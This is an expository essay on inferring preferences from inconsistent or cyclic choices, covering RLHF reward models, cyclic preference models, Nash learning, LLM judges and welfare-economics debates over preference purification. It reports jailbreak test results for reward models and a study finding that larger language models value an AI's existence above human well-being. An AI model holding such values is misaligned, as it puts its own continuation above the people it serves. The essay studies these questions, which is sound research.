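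People can also report their own mistakes. The smoker's regret is the main reason to doubt that she values smoking, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope to base normative assumptions on judgements like hers. But they warn that these judgements are unstable, since the order of survey questions can change what people say about their values. People often fail to see their own biases as well. Psychologists discovered many common biases only recently, which suggests that ordinary reflection doesn't reveal them.

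A smoker's saying "I wish I could quit" is also behaviour. A planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants would fit her words as well as one that makes her say what she wants, so her words help only if we assume that people usually mean what they say about their regrets. That assumption is far more plausible than the assumption that every cigarette reflects a considered preference.

Another kind of evidence is how an agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house of kings and tens. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. This one decision fits both reward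 functions, even though they are exact opposites.

If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half. But the reader would have to trust that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance, and human brains have no labelled variables.

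## Cyclic preferences in language models: training data and measured choices

Developers train language models with a reward function inferred from people's comparisons of answers, and those comparisons often conflict. Researchers also ask the trained models to choose between options and infer a utility function from their choices, which can also be inconsistent.

### Reward models and hidden context

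In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each answer a single number. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour.

Much of the disagreement between raters, which the formula treats as noise, has causes missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which standard she was asked to apply. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these causes hidden context. They prove that if data is unlimited and every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others.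 The canteen employee's fitted utilities depended only on total wins for the same reason.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and the other 20% gain 10. The average user gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but four out of five comparisons go against mentioning the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If the poorer students gained only 1 unit, the average user would lose 0.6 units, but the comparisons would be the same. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, however many it has.

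The fitted reward gets that order right if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Otherwise it can get the order wrong, even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. Zwicker's 28 ballots show how: option a won every majority vote, but b had the highest total. Borda's count also lets a rater help a favored answer win by dishonestly marking down its closest rival.

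Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect hidden context by fitting a range of possible scores to each answer instead of one number. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness comparisons and 77% for the harmlessness comparisons, but only 53% when the two sets were combined. The method detected the conflict without information about which standard each rater used.

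They also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Comparisons used in training | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
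| Range of scores, judged by its low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Fitting a range of scores on its own made the jailbreak problem slightly worse. The improvement came from judging each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that one group of raters would hate. This is sensible for harmful answers, but the same rule would penalise answers that mention the Pell Grant if the richer students disliked reading about it enough.

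### How often to expect a cycle

When raters rank answers differently, their combined preferences can form a cycle even if each rater is consistent. Three answers can be ranked in six ways. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that about 6% of the ways to divide raters among those six rankings produce a cycle.

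If three raters rank three answers at random, the majority preferences form a cycle one time in eighteen. With a hundred answers, about 9,000 sets of three would be cyclic on average. Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This holds even if some answers are better than others, provided that their quality stays within fixed bounds. They conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences.

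The theorem's model of the raters weakens this conclusion. Each rater's ranking is the order in which random alarm clocks go off, one for each answer, as in the derivation of Boltzmann choice. The probability that a rater puts one answer above another therefore follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and a large enough group of such raters would have no cycles except among answers that are exactly tied. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a fixed number of raters about ever more answers, so the theorem is better evidence about small panels than about what people in general prefer.

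### Reward models that keep the cycle

A developer who thinks the cycles are real can replace the single number with a model that can represent them. One approach gives a network two answers at once and trains it to predict which one the rater will choose. This can represent any pattern of preferences, but comparing K answers with one another takes about K² runs of the network.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, need only K runs. Their general preference model gives each answer a list of numbers. In the simplest version there are two, and the log-odds of choosing answer (a, b) over answer (c, d) are

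ad − bc.

If the second number is always 1, this becomes a − c, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Other values allow cycles. Giving lunch A the numbers (1, 0), B (0, 2.20) and C (−0.18, −0.41) reproduces the canteen employee's three proportions, apart from rounding. Longer lists of numbers can reproduce any table of log-odds.

Zhang and colleagues built four small datasets of cyclic preferences from answers that already had separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For example, they might prefer the first answer to the second for honesty, the second to the third for helpfulness, and the third to the first for honesty. Their model predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley–Terry models scored between 50% and 63%. A Bradley–Terry model could not have scored above 67%, because no ranking can match more than two of the three preferences in such a cycle. Because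 the researchers created the cycles by switching criteria, the test doesn't show how common cycles are in raters' own comparisons.

The average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small language model (Gemma-2B) and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one (Llama-3.1-8B). These figures use the list length that scored best on the same test. The larger model improved on chat but did slightly worse on safety and reasoning. The gains are not evidence that the comparisons contained cycles, because a more flexible formula may also fit ordinary preferences better.

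Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found that the general preference model cannot always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. If the model gives each answer two numbers, we can draw the answer as an arrow from the centre of a clock face, and it beats every answer less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Three answers in a cycle are spread around the whole clock, so no fourth arrow can beat all three. Giving each answer more numbers helps, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of them, there is still some cycle for which the model cannot represent such an answer.

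Their solution is to add the two kinds of model together:

log-odds = (difference in reward) + (cyclic score).

An excellent answer can then have a high reward even if there are cycles among the other answers. The method resembles HodgeRank, but HodgeRank calculates the split from a table of comparisons, while Huang and colleagues train a network to learn both parts at once. The two parts are fully separate only if the lists of numbers average to zero across answers. The training fixes the length of each list but only assumes that the lists point evenly in all directions, so some of the ordinary ranking could still end up in the cyclic score.

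On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, Huang and colleagues report consistent improvements, such as 1.23% with Gemma-2B. They emphasise the gains on questions where answers tie, but these questions again need not involve cycles.

### Choosing an answer by playing a game

A preference model with cycles doesn't say which answer is best. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose looking for the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent:

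max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

Here P(π beats π′) is the probability that a rater prefers an answer from π to one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither of the two policies can do better by changing alone. Since the game is symmetric, the solution wins at least half the time against any other policy.

For the canteen employee, this policy serves C with probability 2/3 and A and B with probability 1/6 each. In a cycle of three, each option's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. A's win rate over B is 40 percentage points above an even split, and the other two margins are 10 points, so the shares are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 4. C gets the largest share because only B beats it, and B is a poor choice for an opponent because it loses so often to A. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks A first, so a canteen that fully optimised it would serve A every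 day.

A is better if the canteen cares most about the average, and the Nash policy is better if it cares most about the worst case. Against a lunch picked at random, A wins 60% of the time (counting a tie as half a win) and the Nash policy wins 50%. But A wins only 40% of the time against C, while the Nash policy wins at least 50% of the time against every lunch. The Nash policy is not a utility function, and the fact that it favors C doesn't mean that the employee likes C most.

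Munos and colleagues favour the Nash policy for a different reason. They imagine three groups of people, each with one strong preference, whose preferences together form a cycle. If the groups are almost equal in size, a reward model picks one answer for everyone, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes can switch it to another. The Nash policy gives each answer a probability near one third, and the same change shifts those probabilities only slightly. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, this kind of mixing happens exactly when no single answer beats all the others. Munos and colleagues also note that a reward model depends on which answers the raters compared, whereas a model of the probability that one answer is preferred to another need not. Hamilton and colleagues found that Elo ratings similarly depend on which pairs are matched.

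Simple methods for finding the equilibrium can chase the cycle round and round. The method that Munos and colleagues use, Nash-MD, avoids this by pulling the policy back towards the original model at every step:

1. Blend the current policy with the original model by multiplying weighted powers of their probabilities.
2. For each answer, find the probability that it beats an answer drawn from the blend.
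3. Multiply the blend's probability of each answer by exp(η × that probability), where η sets the size of the step, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

They prove that the latest policy approaches the equilibrium of a game that penalizes moving away from the original model. After T steps, its distance from the equilibrium is at most proportional to 1/T. Many older methods guarantee convergence only for the average of all past policies, which would mean storing many copies of a large language model. Nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt, so in practice they approximate these steps with samples.

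Munos and colleagues tried Nash-MD on summarising text, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. PaLM 2 chose the best of six Nash-MD versions over the RLHF model 59.8% of the time, but the worst only 28.4% of the time. They say the experiment was not meant to show that either approach is better, partly because the two relied on different models of the raters.

Zhang and colleagues use a similar game with log-odds in place of probabilities, which would raise C's share to 73%. In each round, their algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well on average against other answers from the current policy. They trained a Llama 3 model with this algorithm and with an existing one, and compared its answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. In all twelve comparisons, the general preference model gave a higher win rate than Bradley–Terry. But the answers also became longer, and judges tend to favour longer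 answers. After a correction for length, Bradley–Terry was ahead in ten of the twelve.

Huang and colleagues start training with the reward and gradually introduce the cyclic score. With Gemma-2B as the preference model, their method reached 44.75% on the length-corrected measure, well above the baselines they trained with either older model. Since they changed both the preference model and the training method, this comparison doesn't show how much the cyclic score contributed.

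### Language models as judges

Language models now often replace human raters, so their cyclic preferences can enter training data and leaderboards. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models from 2023, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compare answers from three chatbots at a time. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when the three chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive for 20.9% to 22.9%, whichever chatbots it compared. This is little better than chance, since a judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

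Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second, causes part of the non-transitivity. For stronger judges, averaging over both orders reduced non-transitivity by 17% to 44% compared with choosing the order at random. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to reword the instructions, using six prompt templates, brought only limited improvement. It proposes removing inconsistent comparisons from the judge's training data.

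Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 chatbots once they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions. But the strengths of those preferences were still inconsistent, so the ranking depended on which chatbot served as the common opponent. Comparing every pair and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. Cycles in individual judgements therefore matter less for ranking chatbots than for training, where a developer uses each comparison separately.

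Xu and colleagues also come close to measuring curl. For each set of three answers, they predict one win rate from the other two under the Bradley–Terry model, then measure how far the observed rate is from the prediction. The difference is zero exactly when the log-odds have no curl. The difference was roughly twice as large for GPT-3.5-Turbo as for GPT-4-Turbo.

However, a search in October 2026 found no study that applies HodgeRank itself to comparisons made by language models or by the people who rate them. The win rates among Xu and colleagues' 20 chatbots would be a natural first test, since the size of the curl would show how far to trust the chatbots' ranking.

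### Inferring a model's utilities from its choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) treated language models as agents and tried to infer their utilities. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the user receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models, 18 of them open-source, which of two events they would prefer, and required the reply "A" or "B". They chose the pairs that seemed likely to be most informative and asked about each pair several times in both orders.

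They fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each event x has an average utility μ(x) and its own amount of random variation σ(x):

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²]).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the same formula in one of their methods for detecting hidden context. Like the Bradley–Terry model, this formula can't produce a cycle of majorities, so if it fits a language model's choices well, those choices are close to an ordinary ranking.

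As the language models got larger, the fit improved, their answers became more decisive, and the probability of a cycle among three events fell, to below 1% for the largest. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop coherent values as they grow, including some that worried the researchers, such as valuing an AI's existence above human well-being.

The fall in cycles and the rise in decisiveness may be largely the same result. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking and follows it in each comparison with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that three comparisons form a cycle is then

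p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

This is 25% when p is one half, 9% when it is 0.9 and just under 1% when it is 0.99. A model that only became more decisive would therefore show the same fall. The result still counts against stable cycles, because a decisive model with cyclic preferences would produce more cycles. But the events differ greatly in importance, so three chosen at random are usually easy to rank. Cycles could remain common among events of similar value, where GPT-4-Turbo had the most trouble as a judge, without much effect on the average.

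A consistent ranking also need not reflect anything like values. A program that always chose the event with the longer description would make choices with no cycles, and a utility function would fit them perfectly.

### Order and wording

Asking every question in both orders keeps position bias from looking like a preference. A model that always replied "A" would choose each event half the time and appear indifferent between all 500. But an undecided model that picked at random would produce the same totals. Thurstone's formula treats both patterns as noise, although the first model is predictable. A researcher would need separate counts for each order to distinguish the two models.

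Reversing the order also doesn't correct for the effects of wording. If a model prefers an event under one description and rejects it under another, averaging the two gives a utility for a mixture of descriptions that the researcher chose. Erna's apple raised this question of what counts as the same option, and studies based on revealed preference suggest that it matters for language models.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in tasks about risk, time, sharing with others, and food. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) repeats two of these tasks with four models and describes their design. In the risk task, which is much like Choi and colleagues' experiment with Dutch adults, the model divides 100 points between two accounts, 25 times. In the sharing task, one account belongs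 to the model and the other to someone else.

GPT-3.5's average Afriat index was above 0.997 in all four areas, according to *Revealed Rationality*, compared with 0.881 for the Dutch adults. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT was more consistent than people who did the same tasks. Its scores barely changed when they varied the randomness of its replies or the age and gender in the prompt, but did change with the wording of the choice.

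A program could get a perfect score without weighing the options, by always putting 50 points into each account. The test also used only two goods, so it could not detect the longer cycles that Dembo and colleagues looked for. *Revealed Rationality* suggests testing language models with more goods and more budgets, since models can answer far more questions than a human volunteer.

The same paper describes a 2025 study by Wen in which GARP compliance fell substantially when the prompt told a model to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist. This could mean that the model's preferences are unstable, or only that it plays some characters less consistently than others. Either way, the score describes the model's choices under a particular prompt.

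*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) extends GARP to moral questions. Models answer the same survey repeatedly, each time with a different but overlapping set of permitted answers, and each choice reveals a preference for that answer over the other permitted ones. The models' choices varied. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results from all such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. A score for GPT-3.5 is therefore weak evidence about the models of 2026. The 2026 paper also questions the comparison of a prompt to a shopper's budget and a string of text to a basket of goods.

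According to the survey, no study has yet run these tests on models trained with the newer objectives it reviews, which relax the standard assumptions about preferences. Anyone who tests a Nash policy will have to allow for deliberate mixing. If an observer watched a canteen run by the Nash policy trained on the employee's choices, and assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 1, they would infer that C is worth 1.39 more than either other lunch and that A and B are equally good. Yet the employee picked A over B nine times out of ten.

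## Whether the consistent part is what the agent values

Deletion, HodgeRank and the Slutsky corrections all find consistent preferences close to the ones an agent showed. Calling the result the agent's true utility implies that whatever the method discarded was error.

### The case for the repair

The most familiar argument for that step is the money pump. An agent with consistent preferences can't lose $60 the way the university recruit did, so the repair protects the agent from a harm it would itself recognise.

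An adviser who orders lunch for the canteen employee also faces a practical problem. She has to order something, but the employee's preferences form a cycle, so whichever lunch she picks, the employee prefers another.

Finally, a repair that changes as little as possible seems respectful. The adviser takes what she can from the employee's choices and adds only what consistency requires, rather than substituting her own idea of a good lunch.

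These are good reasons to want consistent preferences, but they don't show that the employee already had such preferences behind the cyclic choices. The last reason also depends on everyone agreeing about what counts as a small change.

### What money pumps rule out

Writers on AI safety have often appealed to "coherence theorems". These supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't act as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy, which leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Critics reply that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives a utility function from conditions that include completeness and transitivity, and it isn't about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

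This short proof covers only cycles. Let P(x, y) be the most an agent would pay to switch from x to y, which is negative if the agent would demand payment. Suppose that no round trip has a positive total, so nobody can profit by leading the agent in a circle. If the agent would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, then P(C, A) must be negative, because otherwise the round trip would have a positive total. The agent would therefore demand payment to return to A. Both sides of the dispute accept this result. The proof assumes that the agent has a price for every switch, that its prices don't change over time, and that avoiding exploitation matters, which it may not if nobody is there to exploit the agent.

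The result excludes cycles of strict preference, but a utility function requires more. Suppose a woman can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, even if a dollar is added to the egg. She has a gap in her preferences rather than indifference, because an indifferent person would take the egg with the extra dollar. If she swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, she has lost a dollar. But her preferences don't require her to make the second swap. She can avoid all such losses by never accepting an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. As long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, this rule never makes her act against a preference.

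The recruit could follow the same rule. Suppose she swaps contract A for C, and the dean then offers her B. Under the rule, she can't accept B, because she has turned down A and prefers A to B. She keeps her remaining money, but only by refusing B, which she prefers to C.

Money pumps therefore give the employee a reason to break the cycle, if it is real, but not to rank all three lunches. Someone who prefers A to B and has no settled view of C has no cycle, and can follow the rule without overriding anything. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity also assume complete preferences, so they don't apply to someone who leaves C unranked.

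The loss may not even count against the cycle. The recruit approved of every trade, so by her own standards she gained three improvements for her $60, and she might accept the loss rather than reconsider the trades. But if she refuses the package offer, which is to pay $60 for the contract she already has, then she also has a preference against the round trip as a whole. That preference conflicts with her preferences for the individual trades, and the pump doesn't show which of them she should give up.

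### Is there a rational agent inside?

Welfare economists have argued about the same step under the name "preference purification". Its proponents treat a person's inconsistent decisions as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences she would have acted on if nothing had distorted her reasoning. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) objects that the method pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that it uses psychology to explain the errors without explaining how the inner agent reaches its consistent preferences.

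One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had already received the mug, and could sell it back, wanted a median of $7.12. Both groups had the same options, to go home with a mug or with money. People's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains explains the difference, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Averaging the two, as least squares does, gives $5.12, which was neither group's median.

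Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but unlimited attention, information, reasoning ability and self-control. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice should reveal what Joe really prefers. He knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no correct formula for combining the two. If he can't settle the question by reasoning, he makes no error by taking whichever is in front. If rationality required him to rank them, he would have to invent a ranking, and it would be strange to call that ranking Joe's hidden preference.

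System 2, the slow and deliberate system in Peysakhovich's model, may not be the missing inner agent. Infante and colleagues argue that it probably evolved as an addition to system 1, to help with problems that system 1 couldn't handle. There is no obvious reason to expect a system with that role to have complete preferences of its own.

They accept that people make mistakes. When several suppliers sell identical electricity and a customer picks an expensive tariff, everyone can agree that she chose wrongly, because the options can be ranked by price without relying on her judgement. There is no such independent way to rank cake and fruit.

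Hausman, who endorses purification, replied that it doesn't need an inner agent. When someone cares about her health but goes on sugar binges and regrets each one, her concern and regret are enough to show that she would choose fruit if she were fully rational, whatever goes on inside her head. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged in their rejoinder, *‘On the Econ within’*, that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticised. Fumagalli (2025) takes up the inner-agent objection, among others, in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*.

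Hausman's reply works best if a person's purified preferences are defined as those of the nearest version of that person with consistent attitudes. HodgeRank and deletion make this kind of definition exact, and it doesn't assume a hidden mechanism. But the nearest consistent person is hypothetical, so it is unclear why satisfying her preferences should benefit the real one. A defender can say that her preferences are only fallible evidence of what is good for the real person.

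An agent's preferences may also have more than one nearest consistent version. The woman who binges could become consistent with a single change, either by no longer choosing cake or by no longer caring about her health. General knowledge that health is good for people can decide between the two versions, but that knowledge doesn't come from her choices. The objection about inner agents doesn't defeat this version of purification, though it makes "the closest consistent preferences are what she values" a hypothesis that needs support from somewhere else, rather than a definition.

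A blog post from the London School of Economics suggests that many inconsistent choices involve no mistake. Desires for health or good food are vague, and there may be several permissible ways to trade them off. A person's surroundings may lead her to trade them off one way today and another tomorrow. On this view, an analyst should look for specific evidence of error, such as a false belief, before correcting a choice.

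### Context as part of the option

Joe's choices, like Erna's, may be consistent if the options are described more fully. Infante and colleagues, drawing on Michael Bacharach's work on framing, explain that Joe might see a choice between "the cake at the front" and "the fruit at the back", and like things at the front.

This matters for any method that gives each option one number. Suppose a colleague always shares the employee's table and takes the other lunch, and the employee enjoys having the lighter meal of the two, or the one that smells better next to the other. Then part of what the employee values is a relation between the lunches. HodgeRank would put some of that relation into the cyclic part, and curl removal would discard it.

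Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, argue that theorists should state openly which values they rely on in such cases. Two of the values they formalise conflict when choices depend on context. Under consumer sovereignty, whatever a person chooses in a given context is best for her in that context. Under context-independence, what is best for her doesn't change with the context. If the employee takes A over B at one counter and B over A at another, consumer sovereignty gives two rankings, one for each counter, while context-independence requires someone to overrule one of her choices.

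People who favour a single ranking can reply that many influences on choice are plainly irrelevant. In one field experiment, workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later, and they picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose late in the afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. Few people would defend the influence of hunger here, and it does seem irrelevant, because the time of the decision can't affect how an apple or a Mars bar will taste next week. But even if we ignore the time, we still don't know whether the worker should get the apple or the Mars bar.

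### Could "better than" go in circles?

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have defended the more radical possibility that "better than" is itself intransitive. If so, a person with cyclic preferences might be judging the options correctly.

Their best-known arguments use long chains of comparisons. Two years of agony seem less bad than a slightly milder pain that lasts much longer, which seems less bad than a still milder and far longer pain, and so on until the chain reaches an extremely long mild headache. If every step makes things worse, transitivity implies that the headache is worse than the agony, which many people find impossible to believe. Temkin's explanation is that different considerations matter in different comparisons, with duration mattering most between neighbours in the chain and intensity between its two ends. The coffee drinker's cycle has the same structure.

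John Broome answers that "better than" is transitive by its logic, like other comparatives such as "taller than". This may settle how to use the word "better", but someone could still hold all the judgements in the chain and use a different word for them.

A more informative reply is that an ordinary transitive scale can accommodate most of these intuitions. Suppose that a pain of intensity i lasting t years has a badness of

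i × t/(1 + t).

Two years of agony at intensity 10 then have a badness of 6.67, and ten years at intensity 9 are worse, at 8.18. For any pain in the chain, some slightly milder and longer pain is worse. But a pain with an intensity below 6.67 never becomes as bad as the two years of agony, however long it lasts. The steps therefore have to keep shrinking, and the chain never reaches the headache. An argument that betterness is intransitive has to defend steps of a fixed size all the way to the headache, including comparisons between headaches that last longer than any human life. Intuitions about those comparisons are less trustworthy.

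If Temkin and Rachels are right that "better than" is not transitive, the cyclic part of someone's preferences may reflect something true about value, which a utility function would misrepresent. A researcher would then have to keep both the cyclic part and the consistent part.

### Cycles that belong to groups

One reader of Aird's post objected to removing cycles for a different reason. Condorcet showed that a group's preferences can be cyclic even if every member's are consistent, and the reader thought it better to work out how to respect such cycles than to subtract them. The reader's example was an extremely powerful AI that acts as a referee. It makes any change that benefits someone and harms nobody. It blocks other changes only if a majority prefers the status quo and the two states are not part of a majority cycle. If they are part of one, the AI leaves people to settle the matter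 themselves.

This scheme is attractive because a referee without a complete ranking leaves more decisions to others. In contrast, a powerful AI that maximises a slightly wrong utility function could bring about a terrible outcome.

Another reader replied that the referee can't avoid ranking outcomes. If it finds $100, it could give the money to either of two people, helping one and harming neither. To choose between them, it has to weigh their interests against each other, and those weights amount to a joint utility function. Also, consistency requires only an ordering of possible worlds, and that ordering could place a high value on people keeping power over their own lives.

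The reply shows that consistency and humility are compatible, but not how to find an ordering that combines them. The consistent part is also hardest to call "true" when the choices come from a group. The raters whose comparisons train a reward model may each have a utility function, but the function fitted to their comparisons might not match any of theirs.

### Keeping only what the agent never contradicts

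A researcher who doesn't want to overrule any of the agent's choices can accept an incomplete ranking. In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) rank x above y only if the agent never chooses y when x is available. They show that this is the most discerning criterion that never overrules a choice. According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the rule also avoids unverifiable assumptions about the objectives behind the choices.

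Under weak assumptions, the resulting relation has no cycles. Suppose A ranked above B, B above C and C above A, and the agent at some point had to choose from a menu of all three. It could not take B because A is on the menu, C because B is, or A because C is, so no choice would be possible. The canteen only offered pairs, so if the employee had chosen in a circle on all thirty days, the relation would have a cycle. One day with all three lunches on offer would break it. If the employee took A that day, for example, C would no longer rank above A.

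The real record leaves all three lunches unranked. Without the one day when the employee took B, A would rank above B, and C would still be unranked.

The criterion becomes less informative with more observation, because a single random slip permanently removes the comparison. Someone who picks A over B nine times in ten has a 35% chance of picking A ten days in a row, but only a 0.5% chance of picking it fifty days in a row. The Bradley–Terry model would treat the slip as noise.

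Bernheim and Rangel concede that the criterion is "not universally discerning" and allow refinements. If the canteen discovered that someone had swapped the labels of A and B on the day in question, it could discard that day's choice as misinformed, and A would rank above B. Deletion also removes choices, but only because they conflict with others, whereas here the canteen would have independent evidence of a mistake. But the criterion, like every other method that uses only choices, still ranks smoking first for the smoker who wants to quit.

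### Preferences about preferences

The smoker's regret points to another middle position, which is to let the agent decide what counts as an error. A researcher starts with a reward function R₀ that fits the agent's behaviour and subtracts a bias term B:

R = R₀ − B.

Something belongs in B only if the agent would disown it. People might disown a particular influence, such as a prejudice or the distance to the till. Or they might want their decisions to have a general property that is missing, such as consistency over time.

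Such wishes can also conflict with one another. In a well-known joke, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie rather than blueberry. When the waitress says that there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Most people wouldn't want to decide like that, so they might endorse the principle that adding an option shouldn't change a choice between the original ones. But a dinner guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy can violate this principle, and most people would approve. People can therefore have a preference about how to choose and still judge that it doesn't apply in some cases.

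For the coffee drinker, this kind of evidence could be decisive. Two explanations of her cycle gave opposite rankings, one with health as her real concern and the other with taste. If she regrets the third lump, that supports the health explanation. If she is annoyed to learn that she has been giving up sweetness one unnoticed lump at a time, that supports the taste explanation. A wish merely to be consistent would not help, because it would give her a reason to break the cycle without showing which choice to change.

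It is less clear that reflection uncovers preferences the agent already had. Infante and colleagues recount that the statistician Leonard Savage, considering Allais's two pairs of gambles, at first preferred a guaranteed $500,000 in one pair and the riskier gamble in the other, which violated his own theory. He then rewrote the gambles as prizes on a hundred numbered tickets, noticed that the options in each pair differed only on the same eleven tickets, and reversed one of his preferences, although he still felt the pull of the original one. He may have discovered what he had valued all along, or he may equally have formed a new preference to fit a theory he had already accepted.

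A machine that asks people such questions can also influence the answers by choosing the questions. Letting it learn only from behaviour it could not have affected, such as the previous year's, would limit the problem but also exclude answers to new questions.

### Which preference to give up

Even if everyone agrees that a cycle should be removed, "the smallest change" is undefined until someone chooses how to measure change. Suppose the canteen learns that, on average, the employee would pay 20 pence to have A instead of B, 50 pence to have B instead of C, and £1 to have C instead of A. The employee then cares more about having C instead of A than about having A instead of B, even though they choose A over B reliably and C over A erratically.

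| What the repair minimises | Ranking | Preferences it overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Squared change in log-odds | A, C, B | B over C, C over A |
| Number of choices contradicted | A, B, C or C, A, B | C over A, or B over C |
| Money value of the preferences overruled | B, C, A | A over B |
| Squared change in money value | C, B, A | A over B, B over C |

Five of the six possible rankings come out closest to the employee's preferences under some measure. Only B, A, C does not.

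Each measure depends on a judgement about what would wrong the employee most. Least squares spreads the correction over several preferences, which makes sense if the employee would rather be slightly misrepresented everywhere than badly misrepresented once. Counting contradictions weights every day's choice equally, however much the employee cared about it, which suits an employee who believes they made each choice with equal care. Minimising the money at stake protects the preferences the employee would pay most to satisfy, but in this example it discards the only clear pattern in the record, the nine choices of A over B.

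The employee may well have a view about which preference they would least mind losing. Nobody can infer it from the thirty choices, so an adviser who wants to respect the employee would have to ask.
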